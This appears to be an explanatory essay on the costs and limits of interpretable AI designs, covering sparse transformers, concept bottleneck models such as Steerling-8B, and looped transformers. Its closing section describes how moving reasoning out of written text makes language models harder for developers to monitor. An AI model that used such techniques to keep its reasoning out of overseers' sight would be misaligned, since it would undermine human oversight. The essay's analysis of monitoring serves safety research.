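A readable model can take more labour to maintain, as when a technician has to mark a year of old deliveries as out of date before changing one line. This work tends to recur. At DEC, engineers changed half of XCON's rules every year. A readable design can also need more training compute (the amount of calculation needed to build the model) or perform worse once trained. A developer with enough money can make up for a large increase in compute by using more chips, but money doesn't help if the design can't express what the task requires. For example, a model that predicts apartment prices only by adding up features will overvalue a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, however many sales it learns from.

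### Hand-built knowledge and readable tables

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known argument that structure designed by humans holds AI back, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation perform best in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers who build in their own understanding of a subject get better results at first, but their systems level off. As computation gets cheaper, researchers who scale up search or learning overtake them.

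Sutton's examples include the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about chess. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded in a similar way, by combining search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

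Sutton's argument is against knowledge that people write by hand, and readable knowledge doesn't have to be written that way. Cyc is a good example of what he opposes, and it made no visible progress towards general intelligence in 40 years. Code world models are not a clear case, because a language model finds them by trial and error, and they did very well on ARC-AGI-3. But Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants designers to build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. If he is right, a good method may well discover something too complicated to read, as 1a3orn expects.

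In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that readable models often perform as well as opaque ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as a patient's age. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites her for the further view that high-stakes decisions require models that are readable in themselves, not explanations added afterwards.

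The pneumonia project shows that a gap in accuracy can come from choosing the wrong readable model. In the 1990s, a neural network clearly beat logistic regression, which has a single weight per feature and so can't represent a risk that is high at both ends of a range. The later additive model uses curves, which can represent such a risk and which a doctor can read about as easily as a weight. Caruana and colleagues reported that its accuracy was on a par with the best methods available.

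Sutton and Rudin can both be right, because they have different kinds of input in mind. People have already done much of the work of describing a patient when they fill in a hospital's table with columns such as age, but photographs and sentences don't come with such columns. A network that GPT-6 Astra wrote to recognise handwritten digits, without seeing any examples, was about half as accurate as a trained network of the same design.

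Readability can also reduce a model's accuracy once it is in use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of FICO, a credit-scoring company that chose logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. People who know that the score depends on their debt ratio can raise their score by requesting higher credit limits, without becoming more likely to repay a loan. The score then predicts repayment less accurately.

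### Simple models that people can't read

Lipton also warns against assuming that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are readable by default. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. By that standard, a compact neural network might be more transparent than a long rule list.

Whether a decision tree is readable depends on what the reader wants to know. If each prediction takes 20 yes-or-no questions, a doctor can follow the path for one patient in a few minutes. But a full tree of that depth has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, endpoints, so the doctor can't check what it would do for every possible patient.

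Lipton's other warning concerns the meaning of each part. A weight in a linear model looks like a statement about the world, but its sign can depend on which other features the designer included. He mentions flu vaccination, which could appear to raise or lower the risk of flu. Suppose a study covers 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people, and the vaccine halves the risk in both groups:

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu among vaccinated | Flu among unvaccinated |
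|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 2 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

A model that includes age will associate the flu vaccine with a lower risk of flu, but a model without age will associate it with a higher risk, because old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. Reversing the sign to "correct" the second model would make its predictions worse on the data it learned from, since the problem is the missing age column.

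When comparing the accuracy of a simple model and a neural network, it matters whether the simple model is still readable. Engineers can often improve a simple model by adding hundreds of derived features, such as ratios and products of the original columns. The result may be as accurate as a neural network and still belong to a class of models called interpretable, even if nobody can say what most of its weights mean.

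### Networks with most of their connections removed

For language, where there are no ready-made columns, some researchers have tried to make the network itself easier to read. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a concept can't easily spread over hundreds of neurons.

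They then studied 20 small tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the job with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) network that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the network was using it.

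One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might be able to find the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

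Gao and colleagues predicted one of the model's mistakes by reading another circuit, which controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two opening brackets give 0.05, so the model would wrongly write one. When tested on long nested lists, the model did fail, as did dense models of similar ability.

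The bracket circuit is much harder to find than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out components with another 1,217 connections. Even in these small models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that are also used for other things.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. This would help someone trace a calculation, but they might still be unable to correct a fact by changing one weight, because the same weight can take part in many circuits.

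Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Much of the gap comes from hardware, because weights with scattered zeros don't fit a chip's fastest units well. On an Nvidia H100, the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do only about 60 trillion. The training method also does a lot of computation on weights it then sets to zero, and it leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

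If the price of computation halved every two years, offsetting a 100-fold penalty would take about 13 years and a 1,000-fold penalty about 20, but dense models would have improved by just as much in that time. Gao and colleagues don't expect this kind of sparse network ever to be as efficient as a dense one. One of them later called the published range quite pessimistic, because the team had focused on getting the method to work at all, but still thought sparse networks were unlikely to match dense ones.

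When Gao and colleagues used more compute to train a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights, it predicted code better and had smaller circuits. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and use what they learn to study larger dense models.

Even small circuits take a lot of work to explain. Gao and colleagues explained three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. At that rate, one person would need about 45 years to explain 10,000 such behaviours, and a general-purpose language model presumably has far more. Language models could do much of this work, but someone would still have to check their explanations.

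A sparse model might also help people control a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Like other changes to activations, these don't correct anything stored in the dense model's weights.

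### Sending predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck takes a different approach. It leaves most of the network unreadable but makes its prediction pass through a layer of concepts that people have named. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the original design, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, as

x → c → y.

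The first part of the network turns an input x into scores c for the named concepts, and the second part predicts y from those scores. Training requires correct labels for the concepts as well as for y.

Suppose a clinic uses such a model to flag urgent messages from patients. It calculates 3 × (chest pain) + 2 × (short of breath) − 1 × (wants a refill) and flags anything above 2. For one message, the model scores the three concepts at 0.2, 0.1 and 1, which gives 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2. A nurse reads the message, sees that the patient mentions chest pain, and changes that score to 1. The total becomes 3 + 0.2 − 1 = 2.2, and the clinic flags the message. This corrects only that prediction. To stop the model from making the same mistake on later messages, somebody has to retrain the part that detects chest pain.

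The design performs worse if the answer depends on something that isn't on the list of concepts. Training can get round this through leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond what its label describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The network might output 0.80 for sports articles about men and 0.81 for those about women, and later calculations could use the difference. An inspector would see a plausible score for sports, and anyone who changed that score would also change what the model infers about gender.

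Some designers of text and image generators add a channel for information that the named concepts leave out. This protects performance, but the part of the prediction that uses the extra channel has no ready-made explanation.

### An interpretable model with 8 billion weights

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Software extracted the model's roughly 33,000 named concepts from millions of documents, then used them to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. Nobody could have labelled that much text by hand, but automatic labelling requires more computing and introduces some errors.

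The model's score for each possible next word is a sum,

score = known + unknown + residual.

"Known" is the contribution of the named concepts, "unknown" is the contribution of about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without labels, and "residual" is whatever neither group captures. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual but put it back because the model's abilities declined too much. This is direct evidence that making the model fully readable would have reduced its performance.

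They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's predictions, rising to 89.3% after training to follow instructions. This figure includes unknown concepts. If named concepts contributed 2 to a word's score, unknown concepts 5 and everything else 1, the measure would be 7/8, or 87.5%, although named concepts supplied only a quarter of the total. People can study an unknown concept and name it afterwards, but researchers do the same work on features in ordinary networks.

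The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of other open models of similar size. The two columns use different sets of tests.

| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
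| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling is about 11% below the average of the other models in the first column, which roughly matches the company's description of "within 10%". In the second column, it is 26% below the average. All of these models are far behind the leading models of late 2026.

Readability isn't the only reason for the gap. The other models used 2 to 16 times more training compute. Guide Labs also made mistakes that had little to do with concepts. For much of the training run, the model had to fill in text with more than half of the words hidden, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell. The training data also contained too little mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens with a better mix of data raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 14.0% to 44.4%.

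For a cleaner comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. They concluded that the layer adds a small overhead that stays fixed with scale. The layer's shrinking share of the weights supports this, falling from about 89% in a 10-million-weight model to 4% in Steerling. But it also makes the trend hard to extrapolate. The layer puts the smallest models at a large disadvantage, so results improve unusually fast as its share shrinks, which can't continue once the share is close to zero. Training an 8-billion-weight model without the layer on the same data would be a much better test.

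### Checking the company's claims

Guide Labs' chief executive, Julius Adebayo, makes stronger claims on the company's website than in the paper he wrote with Madsen and colleagues. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026), Adebayo calls the model fully transparent by design, but the paper explicitly denies that the entire model is understandable and limits its guarantee to particular questions about an output. He also writes that users can trace which training documents "drove" an output, but according to the paper, the tool finds documents that resemble the output and does not identify which ones caused it.

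Steering means turning a concept up or down while the model writes. According to the paper, about a third of the less common concepts didn't respond to steering at all after the main training run, though the website presents it as straightforward. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to steering. After that, steering scored 1.148 out of 2 on a test that combines how strongly the concept appears with how well the text reads. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 even before the extra training.

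Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, more than training on 10,000 labelled examples did. That would be useful, but reducing a whole category of output is easier than correcting a particular mistake, because losing some harmless text as well doesn't matter much.

Basu and colleagues tested Steerling on 400 patient messages and invented cases, 144 of which described a medical danger. Steerling detected 51 of these dangers. In the set written by a physician, it caught 47 and missed 85. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger. The best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 dangers it had caught, so it detected fewer dangers than before. Changing random concepts in the same way corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones. The difference between the targeted and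 random changes was no larger than chance would produce.

Oddly, the model performed best with the relevant concepts switched off, which suggests that the changes mostly disrupted it rather than giving it information about the danger. The test also used lists of words such as "emergency" to judge whether the model had flagged the danger, so some of the gains and losses may reflect changes in wording.

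Basu and colleagues tried other methods on Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model of similar size. A simple probe of its activations separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.98), yet the model itself detected only 65 of the 144 dangers. Pushing its activations strongly in the direction associated with correct detections fixed 19 of the 79 misses and broke only 4 of the 65 correct answers. Adjusting sparse autoencoder features changed nothing. The model with readable concepts was therefore no easier to correct in this test, although even the best method left 76% of Qwen2.5's misses uncorrected.

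### Training for the wrong kind of readability

Steerling's concepts and OpenAI's sparse weights both depend on a designer's guess about what readable knowledge looks like. Wentworth argues that if the guess doesn't match how the world is organised, the result will still look like a mess. For example, a list of hospital concepts with no entry for lift stops won't help anyone understand why the robot can't reach the pharmacy, even if the model uses the rest of the list well.

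Ruthenis added that the system might stop working well. Ordinary training succeeds because it lets the network organise knowledge in its own way, and nothing makes the result simple in human terms. A designer can add pressure towards sparse weights or short programs, but light pressure changes little and heavy pressure removes the freedom that made training successful. Ruthenis cited the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty for sparse models as an example.

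But this argument also allows for a system to become both more readable and more capable. If its designers build in something true about the world, the system has less to learn in training. In an example from Sutton's essay, modern vision networks build in convolution, which applies the same small detector to every part of an image. The network then doesn't have to learn separately that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner. So how a readable design affects capability depends partly on how well its designers understand the subject.

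Ruthenis hopes that reading a model such as GPT-3 or GPT-4 would show researchers how to build much more efficient ones. One of the researchers behind the sparse models doubted this and thought the same effort would improve efficiency far more if spent on ordinary capabilities research.

Ruthenis defended the plan for a symbolic world model by arguing that people can consciously use an enormous number of concepts, from cats to grammar, and that reading a superhuman model equally well would reveal a great deal of new knowledge. Another critic agreed about the knowledge but didn't think it would make the approach competitive. The critic expected that what a single scientist does to reach a discovery, such as following a sense for good research, often can't be put into words. The critic's wild guess, "with huge uncertainty", was that the plan would sacrifice about four GPT generations of capability.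 By that guess, if people understood the world model inside a future GPT-10 as well as they understand their own knowledge, the readable model would be about as useful as GPT-6.

Participants in these discussions treat one GPT generation as roughly a 100-fold increase in compute, so four generations would be a 100-million-fold increase (100⁴). That is far more than the penalty for sparse models, and no developer could make up for it by buying more chips. But the figure comes from applying someone else's rule of thumb to one informed critic's guess about usefulness, so it shows how pessimistic that critic was, not how much compute such a model would need.

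### Moving reasoning out of text

Developers also have a reason to make models less readable. The strongest language models write out reasoning before they answer, and this is the easiest part of their thinking for people to read. But writing is a slow way for a network to pass information from one step to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while 4,000 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 64,000 bits. A network that keeps more of its reasoning in activations might therefore need fewer written steps.

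One way to do this is with a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs through its 22 layers twice, so it does as much calculation per token as a 44-layer model but stores only half as many layers. SMELT, another looped design, reaches the same accuracy as an ordinary transformer with 6.8% to 18% less training compute, by its developers' estimate. This reduction is small compared with the penalty for sparse weights, but it gives developers a reason to move away from readable text.

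It is disputed whether GPT-6 Astra uses looping. Shortly before its release, The Information reported that it does and that this obscured its reasoning. OpenAI has not confirmed the design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused and said that the number of steps Astra computes in sequence for each token is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would be consistent with either two passes through the same layers or a network with more layers.

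In its safety report, OpenAI describes Astra's written reasoning as somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it is shorter and less informative. Looping may not be the cause, since more capable models make fewer false starts and so have less to write down. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to do equally well, but few people would conclude from this that Sol hides its reasoning. Pachocki considers written reasoning a fragile source of information about models and thinks it is getting worse, for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

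Written reasoning has never been a complete record of what a network computes. OpenAI has hidden most of it from users since its first reasoning model, so losing readable reasoning would mainly affect developers who monitor the text for signs of trouble. The hospital robot's log, for example, might no longer contain the step "the freight lift stops at floor 5", which a technician would have recognised as false.

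Looping might, however, make some corrections in the weights more effective. GPT-J often could not use a fact edited into an early layer for the second step of a question, because it had already passed that layer when it finished the first step. A looped network would run that layer again on its next pass, so the edited fact could then affect the answer, although the step that used it would not appear in the text.
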